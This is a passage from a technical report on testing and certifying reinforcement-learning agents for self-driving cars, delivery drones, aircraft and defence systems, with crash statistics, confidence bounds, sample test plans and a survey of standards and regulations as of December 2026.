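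The record provides much more evidence about injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes where about 1,026 were expected. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, Waymo's figures up to March 2026 show a 94% reduction over about 221 million miles. That is 47 fewer crashes, which implies about three where about 50 were expected. Even with so few crashes, the 95% upper bound on the expected count is 7.8, so the reduction is at least 84% if the human benchmark is right.

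An independent study found a smaller difference for crashes in general, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The record therefore provides little evidence about how the cars would perform on a country road in snow.

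The cumulative record also provides little evidence about any one version of the software. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total up to September 2025, so more than 40% of the miles up to March 2026 came from the last six months. The rest were driven over several years, during which Waymo kept changing its software. The company breaks its mileage down by city, not by version. If a new version caused serious crashes at ten times the average rate, it would add about one crash to the total in two weeks, or 8 million miles, and nobody could tell this from bad luck.

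A team can test a single version on more frequent outcomes, such as serious-injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have one about every 4.4 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a version is no worse than human drivers, a team needs about 13 million miles without such a crash. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in just over three weeks. A version that matches the company's record has an 84% chance of passing.

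But a version that only matches human drivers would be much less safe than Waymo's earlier versions, which averaged one serious crash per 74 million miles. To show that a new version is no worse than that average, the company would need to drive 220 million miles without a serious crash, which would take more than a year. The team can therefore detect a very bad update from road miles within weeks, but it needs other evidence to rule out a moderate regression.

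### Scenario families instead of a wind grid

Testers could vary the wind and the number of trees for the forest drone. For a car, they can group traffic situations into *scenario families*, each built around one event, such as a cut-in, where another vehicle moves into the gap ahead. They vary the size of the gap, the difference in speed and how sharply the other driver steers. Within each family, they can add sensor faults like those that Lambertenghi and colleagues tried on a real car.

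The results of the families combine into a crash rate per mile:

$$r = \sum_k \lambda_k\,p_k$$

Here λₖ is the exposure rate, the number of times per mile that the car meets a situation from family *k*, and *p*ₖ is the probability that it then crashes. Traffic data provide both λₖ and the weights used to calculate *p*ₖ, which must count common gaps and speeds more than rare ones.

Suppose a truck meets a close cut-in every 100 miles, and the team decides that cut-ins may cause serious crashes at no more than a tenth of the overall human rate of serious crashes. That limit is one crash per 44 million miles, or one per 440,000 cut-ins. Without importance sampling, the team would need to simulate about 1.3 million cut-ins without a serious crash to show that the truck meets it. The cut-in frequency and the one-tenth share are invented, but any realistic values would require a large number of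 simulations.

Traffic data also have a weakness that wind records do not. An agent that leaves a long gap ahead probably invites more cut-ins than the human drivers in the data experienced, so the team should measure λₖ in the car's own driving logs and check it again after every update.

The simulated drivers must be modelled as carefully as the simulated physics. Drivers that repeat recorded movements cannot brake for the test car and may hit it, while drivers that yield too readily will prevent crashes that would happen on a real road. Testers should run each family with several driver models and treat a result that depends on the choice of model as uncertain.

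### Importance sampling on a commercial truck

Warner and colleagues applied two search methods to Torc's planner in one family of scenarios, in which another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At every time step, they added an error to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. The errors followed a normal distribution that widened with distance. For a vehicle 50 m ahead, the typical error along the road was 2 m.

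The first method is adaptive stress testing, in which a trained adversary chooses the errors. The second trains a diffusion model on the most dangerous error sequences found so far, then uses it to generate new ones.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0% | No collisions |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |
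| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |

The search methods chose the errors, so neither 3.1% nor 94.6% is the truck's failure rate. Adaptive stress testing relied on far less likely errors than the diffusion model did, and its collisions tended to follow a similar pattern. Warner and colleagues use importance sampling to find failures but do not weight those failures to estimate a rate. Only random testing gives a direct estimate. It produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts the 95% upper bound at 0.15% per run. If close cut-ins happened every 100 miles, that bound would still allow a collision every 67,000 miles.

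The team treated its error model as a worst case allowed by a specification, rather than measuring the errors of a real sensor, and argued that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as in the simulation. This argument has a gap because the model draws a fresh error at each step, so it greatly understates the probability of a steady bias, such as a misaligned sensor that is wrong by 1 m for the whole manoeuvre.

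Warner and colleagues grouped the collisions from adaptive stress testing by their error patterns and found three distinct groups. The typical patterns caused collisions again in every scenario the team tried. The team did not compare any of these failures with a real truck.

### Near misses as a stand-in for crashes

Near misses are more common than crashes, so a test of the same size yields more of them. Two widely used measures depend on the gap *g* to the vehicle ahead and the speed *v* at which the gap is closing:

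$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{g}{v}, \qquad \text{required braking} = \frac{v^2}{2g}$$

A truck 12 m behind a car and closing at 10 m/s will hit it in 1.2 seconds unless one of them changes speed or direction. If the car holds its speed, the truck has to brake at about 4.2 m/s² to avoid hitting it.

Warner and colleagues counted a time to collision below 1.5 seconds as a near miss. In the 300 runs with the diffusion model, 19 fell below this limit, and nine of those ended in a collision. The warning came 2.24 seconds before impact on average. This shows that the measure identifies dangerous runs, but the share that end in a crash will differ in ordinary traffic, where nobody is choosing the worst sensor errors.

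The team also used required braking to assign blame, classing four of the nine collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have needed to brake harder than its limit of 7 m/s². But on average, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. Earlier braking might have prevented the crash unless the other vehicle had only just moved into the truck's path, so a qualification test should count these collisions as failures until someone has examined them.

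Waymo's record shows that the rate of minor events can be a poor guide to the rate of serious ones. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with an inflated airbag than human drivers did, and 94% fewer with serious injuries. A forecast using the human ratio between the two kinds of crash would have predicted nine serious crashes instead of three. That forecast would have overestimated the danger, but the same method could underestimate it for a system that avoids minor bumps but sometimes fails to see a pedestrian. Near misses are useful for choosing scenarios and comparing versions, but a team can estimate a crash rate from them only if it has measured how the two are related for its own system.

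### Self-play over 1.6 billion kilometres

In *self-play*, an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built a simulator called Gigaflow in which one network controls up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians at once. Each copy has its own destination and reward weights, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

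The agent beat the previous best results on three public driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In a separate long test, it drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. For comparison, the team cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for US drivers and one crash per 24,800 km in a San Francisco study. These human figures differ by a factor of 33, which shows how much such distances depend on location and on what counts as a crash.

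The long test was also much easier than driving on a real road. All the other road users were copies of the same agent, and the team set every copy to put safety first. The team reduced the random disturbances and let the agents adjust their controls more often than in training. The agents never had to recognise anything in a camera image.

The agent's results were very different among other kinds of simulated drivers. On the benchmark built from Waymo's recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The team blamed nearly all of them on the other vehicles or on scenarios that began with a collision, and judged that the agent could have avoided five. The scenarios last 8 to 14 seconds, so this is about one avoidable collision every 20 to 34 hours of driving. They include merges and difficult turns, so this figure is not a rate for ordinary traffic either. But it is so far from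 17.5 years that the longer figure cannot be used as evidence about driving among people.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make no claim about real roads, and later work suggests that transfer to them will be hard. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main challenges, because an agent that maximises its reward may behave in ways people cannot predict. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to develop self-play agents for eventual use in Tartu, Estonia, but the agents did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

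### What standards and rules ask for

Three voluntary standards cover most of this subject. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but cannot detect a pedestrian against low sun. Developers who follow it search for unknown dangerous scenarios as well as testing the known ones. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of machine-learned components in road vehicles. UL 4600 sets out what the safety case for a whole autonomous product must address.

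The United Nations has two new sets of rules with similar content because its member countries work under two separate vehicle agreements. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted both sets in June 2026. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise each other's approvals. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives them six months to object to draft Regulation No. 185. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot be in force before late January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, each country decides how much of the global technical regulation to put into its own law and can decline with a written explanation, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

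| Document | Status in December 2026 | Use of statistics from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022, voluntary | Allowed, if the developer justifies the simulation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, voluntary | Can support the safety argument |
| UL 4600 | First published in 2020, voluntary | Can support the safety case, if the developer justifies the simulation |
| Draft UN Regulation No. 185 | Open to objections until late January 2027 | Can support the safety case |
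| UN global technical regulation | Adopted, awaiting national decisions | Allowed alongside track and road tests |

None of these documents specifies an acceptable failure rate or a sufficient number of simulated runs. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the UN's global regulation relies on a safety case instead of a single performance figure. In *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), GlobalAutoRegs' collection of the forum's documents, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group similarly explains that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports from the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A developer can therefore submit an upper confidence bound from simulation, but it has to defend both the pass mark and the simulator.

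Regulators are paying particular attention to the simulator. The European Union's existing rules for automated driving include criteria for judging results from virtual test tools. A June 2026 proposal to amend the UN's global regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document each simulation tool's scope and limits. Paired runs on a real car would be a good way to meet this requirement.

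In the United States, NHTSA is also rewriting its 2017 guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and verification among the possible chapters. The guidance will be voluntary, and the agency is accepting comments until at least July 2027.

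## Adapting the procedure to drones and other aircraft

A car in trouble can usually brake and stop at the roadside, but a drone falls if it cuts its motors, so its fallback controller has to keep it flying until it reaches somewhere to land. The right place depends on who is below and what else is flying. A straight descent is reasonable over an empty field, but elsewhere it could end on a road or cross the path of a helicopter.

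### Wind, navigation and battery

Wind affects both how well the agent steers and how far the fallback controller can fly the drone. Suppose a drone with an airspeed of 15 m/s is 3 km from its landing site. In still air it gets there in 200 seconds. Against a 10 m/s wind it covers 5 m of ground per second, so it needs 600 seconds and about three times the energy. A rule that sends the drone home at 30% battery could therefore fail on a windy day even if it works on a calm one.

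Weight limits the backup equipment a drone can carry. The power needed to hover rises roughly with weight to the power of 1.5, so adding a 200 g parachute to a 2 kg drone increases that power by about 15% and shortens every flight.

The other main danger is losing satellite navigation, and wind can make this worse. *ScenicProver* (2025) includes a simulated drone that has to fly along a wall at a set distance. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. With poor reception, an occasional satellite reading is far off. In strong wind, the drone tilts, the camera loses track of features on the ground, and the drone follows its commands less accurately. Wind therefore weakens the backup that the drone needs when reception is poor. Testers should combine strong wind with poor reception, because testing them separately would miss this effect.

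### Keeping drones apart when satellite navigation degrades

Delivery drones can avoid each other by broadcasting their positions and adjusting their speeds, but only if the positions are accurate. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested two ways of protecting a reinforcement-learning agent from position errors. Each simulated episode had about 65 drones on crossing and merging routes. Every second, each drone's agent chose to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. The developers had trained the agent only with accurate positions.

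At the highest severity, the errors reached 60 m in each coordinate and 2 m/s in speed, and they always made the traffic look safer than it was. Both filters first worked out the most dangerous arrangement of traffic consistent with the readings. The *action filter* then replaced any command that broke a barrier condition based on distance and closing speed. The *observation filter* instead showed the agent the dangerous arrangement as if it were real and left its commands unchanged.

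The table shows how many times per episode two drones came within 100 m of each other, with and without the observation filter. Each figure comes from 100 episodes, and the filter was set for errors of up to 70% of the maximum.

| Severity of the errors | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 35% | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
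| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei report that the average fell by 90%, from 0.24 to 0.02. The average of the six rows here fell by 87%, from 0.27 to 0.035, so the published averages probably include other severities they tested. The average minimum separation rose from 250 m to 375 m.

With accurate navigation, however, losses of separation rose from about two to about eight per 100 episodes with the filter on. Chance alone would produce a rise this large about 5% of the time, but a more pessimistic setting also did worse than no filter in these conditions, so the effect is probably real. This matters because navigation is good most of the time in many places. The filter prevents 0.30 losses of separation per episode at a severity of 50%, but adds 0.06 per episode when navigation is accurate. If fewer than one episode in six has degraded navigation, a filter that is always on would cause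 more losses than it prevents.

An operator could switch the filter on only when the receiver reports a poor signal. That would help with reflections from buildings, but spoofing produces false signals that look good. Detecting spoofing requires a second source of position, such as a camera.

The action filter made no measurable difference. Zongo and Wei explain that its barrier condition covers only the next second, while the agent has learned to resolve conflicts through sequences of speed changes over many seconds, and overriding one command can disrupt the sequence. When they gave closing speed a very large weight in the condition, the drones did worse than with no filter.

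They also argue that the action filter might still suit a regulator who wants a provable guarantee, but their results weaken this argument. The filter almost always had a permitted command to choose from, yet drones lost separation about as often with the filter as without it. At least one assumption behind the guarantee must therefore have failed, perhaps the limit on the errors or the prediction of how the other drones would move.

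The observation filter also makes drones slow down earlier and more often, which lengthens flights and uses more battery. Zongo and Wei did not measure the added flight time or battery use. They also assumed that every drone knew the others' headings correctly. An attacker who could falsify headings might make a head-on approach look like a harmless crossing.

### Checking every layout of a mission

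Random tests can miss a rare arrangement of obstacles. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues) describes a way to check every arrangement within set limits. It models a mission as a series of steps in which a drone moves, uses battery and has to avoid obstacles and no-fly zones. The mission fails if the drone reaches a state from which it cannot recover safely. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together, then searches for a permitted layout and flight that break the mission's requirements. It either finds a concrete example for the team to examine or proves that none exists, which means the mission plan meets those requirements for every layout in the model.

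If any three of an airspace's 1,000 cells may be blocked, there are about 166 million possible layouts. If one in a million of these traps the drone too far from home, 10,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of including such a layout. The solver would find one or prove that there are none.

The proof concerns an abstract mission plan, so it leaves out most of what a reinforcement-learning agent does. Ul Ain and colleagues' model contains no gusts, sensor errors or neural network. The proof could show that a route always leaves enough battery to return, but only if the drone follows the route and uses no more energy than the model assumes. A team should therefore base the model's energy use on the strongest headwind in which it permits flight, and use test flights to show that the agent stays on the route. The method also gives no failure rate, because it ignores how often each layout occurs.

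### A sample test plan for a small delivery drone

The numbers in this plan are illustrative. The drone weighs 2 kg, flies at an airspeed of 15 m/s and makes six-minute deliveries over a quiet forest. A frozen agent flies it between take-off and landing, with a runtime monitor and a fallback controller that can land it.

**1. List the hazards and choose the perturbations.** Each hazard needs at least one perturbation that could cause it.

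| Hazard | Perturbation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Comes within 2 m of an obstacle | Steady wind | 0 to 14 m/s |
| | Gusts of 1 to 3 seconds | Up to 5 m/s above the steady wind |
| Leaves its flight corridor | Steady error in satellite position | 0 to 60 m |
| | Loss of satellite signal | 1 to 60 seconds |
| Cannot reach a landing site | Battery capacity | 70% to 100% of new |
| | Parcel weight | 0 to 500 g |
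| Does not recover from a steep turn | Motor thrust | 80% to 100% |
| | Command delay | 0 to 100 milliseconds |
| Comes within 100 m of another drone | Crossing traffic | 0 to 3 drones |
| | Error in their reported positions | 0 to 60 m |

**2. Finding the operating limits.** The team flies 200 simulated episodes at each level of each perturbation, then combines wind with each of the other perturbations. It raises the wind speed in steps of 1 m/s because the forest drone in the RL-STPA study went from rare to frequent failures somewhere between two wind speeds 4.5 m/s apart. Suppose this agent copes with wind of up to 10 m/s.

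**3. Run the acceptance test.** The pass mark is one dangerous failure in 10,000 flights, as calculated earlier for a quiet forest with a tenth of the allowance given to the agent. The team plans 78,000 new simulated flights, drawn from the conditions expected in service, and accepts up to three dangerous failures. Three or fewer would show with 95% confidence that the agent meets the pass mark. An agent that fails once in 50,000 flights would pass about 93% of the time. One hundred copies of a simulator running in real time would finish the flights in a little over three days.

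**4. Flight tests.** The team picks the 12 successful simulated flights that came closest to failing. These might include one that lost the satellite signal in a crosswind, or one that returned against the wind with an old battery and a heavy parcel. The team flies each case five times over closed ground and compares the paths with the simulated ones. It then makes 299 flights in randomly drawn service conditions. If none ends in a dangerous failure, the team can be 95% confident that the real failure rate is below 1%.

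That is still 100 times the pass mark. Under the same assumptions as before, a 1% failure rate is acceptable only where a failing drone would hit someone at most once in 100,000 failures, so the drone has to stay over closed ground. Supporting the forest pass mark with real flights alone would take 29,956 flights without a failure, or about 300 days for ten drones each making ten flights a day.

**5. Enforce the wind limit.** The wind estimate can be wrong by 1 m/s, and the wind can rise by 1 m/s every second during the 1.5 seconds that detection and handover take. To stay within the 10 m/s limit, the monitor therefore hands over to the fallback controller when the estimate reaches 7.5 m/s. The team tests the fallback controller separately in winds of up to 12 m/s. The route stays within 500 m of a cleared landing site. The drone would need 167 seconds to fly that far against a 12 m/s wind,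 so the monitor also hands over when the battery has only enough charge for three minutes of flight plus the landing.

**6. The team sets the conditions for retesting.** If the weights change, the team runs a complete new acceptance test. If the propellers, sensors, software or flight computer change, it repeats the edge cases on hardware, and repeats the simulated tests if the hardware results no longer match the simulation. If the monitor intervenes twice as often as predicted from the wind records, the team stops flying and recalculates the failure rate using the wind the drones flew in.

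### Using SAFE-RL to look for gaps

Another way to check such a plan is to ask its developers standard questions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for this called SAFE-RL. It breaks three goals (readiness for the real world, risk management and human control) into ten subgoals and 17 questions, which developers are expected to answer with evidence. The framework uses questions because a conventional safety case starts by asserting that a system is safe, which can encourage people to look for support and overlook problems.

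Three developers applied the questions to their own work. One was using reinforcement learning to keep small drones away from obstacles and each other, and another was using it to save battery and plan drone routes. The third application involved command and control of small ground vehicles, although the abstract describes all three as drone applications.

One question asks whether the system can detect conditions unlike those in training. The developer of the obstacle-avoidance drones proposed the Mahalanobis distance:

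$$D(o) = \sqrt{(o-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (o-\mu)}$$

Here *o* is the current observation, μ is the average observation in training, and Σ describes how much the readings normally vary and how they vary together. A large *D* means the combination of readings is unusual. Checking *D* could detect a violent gust, but a satellite-navigation position that is wrong by 40 m may look ordinary.

The route-planning developer admitted they had no complete answer and assumed that the drone would already have a way to detect anomalies. The published table has a tick beside this answer, perhaps to show that the question applied. Dearstyne and colleagues set no failure rates or pass marks, so good answers cannot qualify an agent. The questions are more useful for finding omissions. For example, the sample plan doesn't cover what a human supervisor sees during a flight or what data investigators would have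 after a crash.

### Why aviation software rules fit a neural network badly

Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and back. They then test the code against the requirements and measure how much of it the tests run. Code that no test runs may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unrequested function.

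*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) shows how this works for conventional drone software. In several files, the first tests ran fewer statements and branches than expected. The analysis tool identified the untested paths, so the developers could write tests for them.

A neural network runs nearly the same code for every input, multiplying numbers by weights, adding them up and applying a simple function. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test case can therefore achieve 100% code coverage. One calm flight past one tree could run all the code without testing how the drone handles wind. Tracing requirements to code fails for a similar reason. An engineer can trace "multiply these inputs by these weights" to a line of code, but no particular weight implements "keep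 2 m from obstacles".

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed an addition called *learning assurance* in its 2024 concept paper. Developers must show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model works on new data. For supervised learning, much of the evidence concerns the data set. A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data by acting in a simulator, so the equivalent evidence has to cover the simulator, the reward and the range of training conditions.

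### The rules in December 2026

| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, publication due 31 December 2026 | Outside the first version |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance published in March 2024 | Left for a later issue |
| EASA's proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07 | Consultation closed in March 2026 | Left for a later extension |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Consultation closed in August 2026 | Included |
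| FAA roadmap for AI safety | Published in 2024 | No separate approval route |
| Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) | In use for European drone operations | No separate category |
| ASTM F3269 | Revised in 2021 | Can apply to the system around the agent |

The joint industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it for 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a first version limited to assurance levels C and D, which excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. An agent that flies a passenger aircraft would probably need a higher level.

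EASA has moved furthest towards covering reinforcement learning. Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance adds reinforcement learning and what EASA (2026) calls "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. A delivery drone that flies itself would fall into that category. The binding rules proposed in November 2025 cover only systems that assist people or work with them, and only supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

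The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, decides case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes. The pilot makes the decision, so the function needed only level D. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts in late September 2026.

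*SORA* is a more practical route for small drones because it assesses the whole operation. It combines the risk to people on the ground with the risk of meeting other aircraft to determine how much evidence the operator must provide. An agent's test results can support the application, but *SORA* includes no procedure for qualifying a neural network.

*ASTM F3269* describes how to surround a complex function with a monitor and a recovery function that engineers can assure by conventional means. This suits a reinforcement-learning agent because the safety argument can rest mainly on these simpler parts. The agent still needs testing, because one that keeps triggering the recovery function will often land the drone away from its destination.

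None of these documents gives an established way to approve an agent that keeps learning in flight. EASA's 2024 guidance and the first version of the joint standard are written for agents trained before use, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's first approvals will cover only models that stay fixed after deployment. A monitor might contain the immediate danger from a learning agent, but the drone would fly each updated version before anyone had tested it.

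## Adapting the procedure to defence systems

A military agent faces opponents who look for its weaknesses and exploit any they find. A delivery drone has to cope with gusts and poor satellite reception, but usually not with deliberate attacks. The original US directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy*, lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target.

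Test teams have little data from combat, and armed forces keep much of it secret, so any estimate of how often a condition will occur is partly a guess. Failures can kill civilians, so harm to bystanders needs its own, stricter limit. Every use must also comply with the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from military targets and forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

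### Why random tests do not cover an opponent who learns

When Raz and colleagues tested the high-speed vehicle, its agent coped with moderate pushes in the first 20 seconds of the descent but could not recover from a push between 25 and 30 seconds. A push at a random moment in the first 30 seconds has a one in six chance of landing in that window, but an opponent who knew about the window would aim for it every time.

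Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the agent fails in condition *x*, *P*(*x*) the probability that a random test includes that condition, and *A* the set of conditions an opponent can create:

$$p_{\text{random}} = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x), \qquad p_{\text{opponent}} = \max_{x \in A} f(x)$$

A confidence bound from random tests applies only to the agent's failure rate against random patterns. Suppose one decoy pattern in 100,000 always defeats an agent. A test with 29,956 random patterns has a 74% chance of missing all such patterns. The testing team would then correctly report, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails against no more than one random pattern in 10,000. An opponent who found a bad pattern could still defeat the agent every time.

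Experiments in games have shown that a learning opponent can find such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents against frozen agents that controlled simulated robots. Some opponents won without playing the game well, by moving in strange ways that disrupted the other robot's behaviour. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues did the same to KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. Their adversary won more than 97% of its games by causing KataGo to make serious blunders, and human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help.

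Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), including repeated training against new adversaries and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against the defended program.

### Testing with adaptive opponents and held-back tactics

Testing an agent against varied opponents is a reasonable start. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a simulated air-combat contest with eight finalist teams before it flew any agents. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes how the teams practised against DARPA's own agents, one another's agents and expert human pilots. But opponents who do not adapt to the agent may never discover what defeats it.

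The test team should therefore train new adversaries against every frozen agent it is considering for qualification, and report how often they win and how much practice they needed. An agent that an adversary can beat after 1,000 practice episodes is in more danger than one that takes 100 million to beat, particularly if the enemy might capture a copy to practise on. Even if no adversary succeeds in testing, a better-funded opponent might succeed by searching for longer.

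The team should also hold back some tactics from the developers. Suppose officers devise 20 such tactics and the agent handles them all. The 95% upper bound on the share of similar tactics that would defeat it is 13.9%, and repeating each tactic 1,000 times would not reduce this figure. The bound assumes that the enemy's tactics would resemble those the officers devised.

Limits on use can make it harder for an enemy to learn an agent's weaknesses. Commanders can restrict how often the agent meets the same opponent, keep it away from places where the enemy could capture it, and withdraw every copy after an unexplained defeat. They also need another way to do the agent's job while it is out of service.

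### The Army programme behind RLQP and RL-STPA

The Army Armaments Center at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey wrote the research topic that led to both methods. The Center asked for ways to verify and assure machine learning in safety-critical armaments, under a scheme that funds small companies to work with research institutions. Werner and colleagues describe a first phase in which the company OptTek and the University of Alabama in Huntsville developed measures for data sets and models. Under the same topic, Senczyszyn and colleagues at Michigan Technological University, the company ARiA and the Armaments Center developed the reinforcement-learning methods.

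Army Regulation 770-3 governs *materiel release*, the approval a system needs before the Army sends it to units. Evaluators have to provide evidence that the system is safe, suitable and supportable. A separate legal review checks whether a weapon complies with the law of armed conflict. An agent's qualification results would contribute evidence to these existing decisions but could not replace them.

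MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard for system safety, supplies the method for assessing hazards. For software, it also requires a level of rigour in the requirements, design, code and testing. Werner and colleagues explain that this is meant to ensure a fully deterministic product. A frozen agent can be fully deterministic, since developers can make it give the same command whenever it receives the same observation, but this does not show how it will respond to an observation it has never received.

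### The weighted safety score

Werner and colleagues also proposed a *safety score* for armaments in 2024. Salman, Ghubaish and colleagues, in *Safety Score as an Evaluation Metric for Machine Learning Models*, had introduced it for programs that detect computer intrusions. It applies to classifiers, such as a program that sorts objects into targets and non-targets. Petty (2025), in *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*, gives the formula:

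$$S = \frac{w_{tp}\,tp + w_{tn}\,tn}{w_{tp}\,tp + w_{tn}\,tn + w_{fp}\,fp + w_{fn}\,fn}$$

Here *tp* and *tn* are the numbers of targets and non-targets that the program identified correctly, *fp* is the number of non-targets it mistook for targets, and *fn* is the number of targets it missed. Experts estimate the cost of each outcome and divide it by the sum of the four costs to get the weights *w*. If all the weights are equal, the score is the program's accuracy.

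Petty's illustrative weights are 0.90 for a false target, 0.09 for a missed one, 0.009 for a correct detection and 0.001 for a correct rejection. The table applies them to two invented classifiers, each tested on 100 targets and 900 non-targets.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed targets | 10 | 40 |
| Non-targets mistaken for targets | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Safety score with Petty's weights | 0.16 | 0.21 |
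| Safety score with the two error weights swapped | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Petty's weights favour B, which rarely mistakes a civilian lorry for a target. The swapped weights favour A and might suit a ship's defences, where one missed missile could sink the ship. Werner and colleagues suggest making the weights less subjective by deriving them from the military's standard definitions of risk or from a system's list of reliability failures. Experts still have to decide which category each outcome belongs in.

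If the experts give a correct detection ten times the weight, A's score rises from 0.16 to 0.50, although its mistakes are the same. If they set the weights for all correct results to zero, which seems natural, every classifier that makes any mistake scores zero. Petty warns that zero weights can make the score uninformative. To correct another weakness, he replaces the share of targets in the test with the share expected in use. If only 1% of objects in service are targets, A's score falls from 0.16 to 0.11.

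The score is even less suitable for accepting a reinforcement-learning agent. Testers could weight different kinds of episode, but enough harmless successes would then offset a lethal failure. The score also does not allow for chance. Calculating a separate upper confidence bound on the rate of each type of dangerous failure avoids both problems.

### One hazard in the military risk matrix

MIL-STD-882E combines the severity of a possible accident with its probability. Severity depends on the potential for death or injury, environmental damage or financial loss, as AcqNotes' *Risk & Safety Management* explains. A briefing published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, reproduces the matrix:

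| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard defines the probability levels in words. Valid numerical data can help a team choose a level, but the standard does not require them, according to another NDIA briefing. An appendix to the standard gives example probability thresholds for the life of one item: 10% or more is frequent, 1% to 10% is probable, 0.1% to 1% is occasional, 0.0001% to 0.1% is remote, and anything lower is improbable. A programme needs formal approval to use its own definitions, according to the U.S. Air Force (2014).

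Take an uncrewed supply vehicle whose agent might drive too close to a soldier at speed. This could kill the soldier, so the severity is catastrophic. If *k* is the probability that such a failure kills someone and *L* is the number of trips in the vehicle's life, an upper confidence bound *p*ᵤ on failures per trip gives:

$$P_{\text{life}} \le 1 - (1 - k\,p_U)^L$$

Suppose one failure in 50 is fatal and each vehicle makes 1,000 trips. The table shows what failure-free tests would support at 95% confidence.

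| Test trips without a failure | Bound on failures per trip | Bound on a death in the vehicle's life | Probability level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 18% | Frequent | High |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2% | Probable | High |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.2% | Occasional | High |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 0.02% | Remote | Serious |
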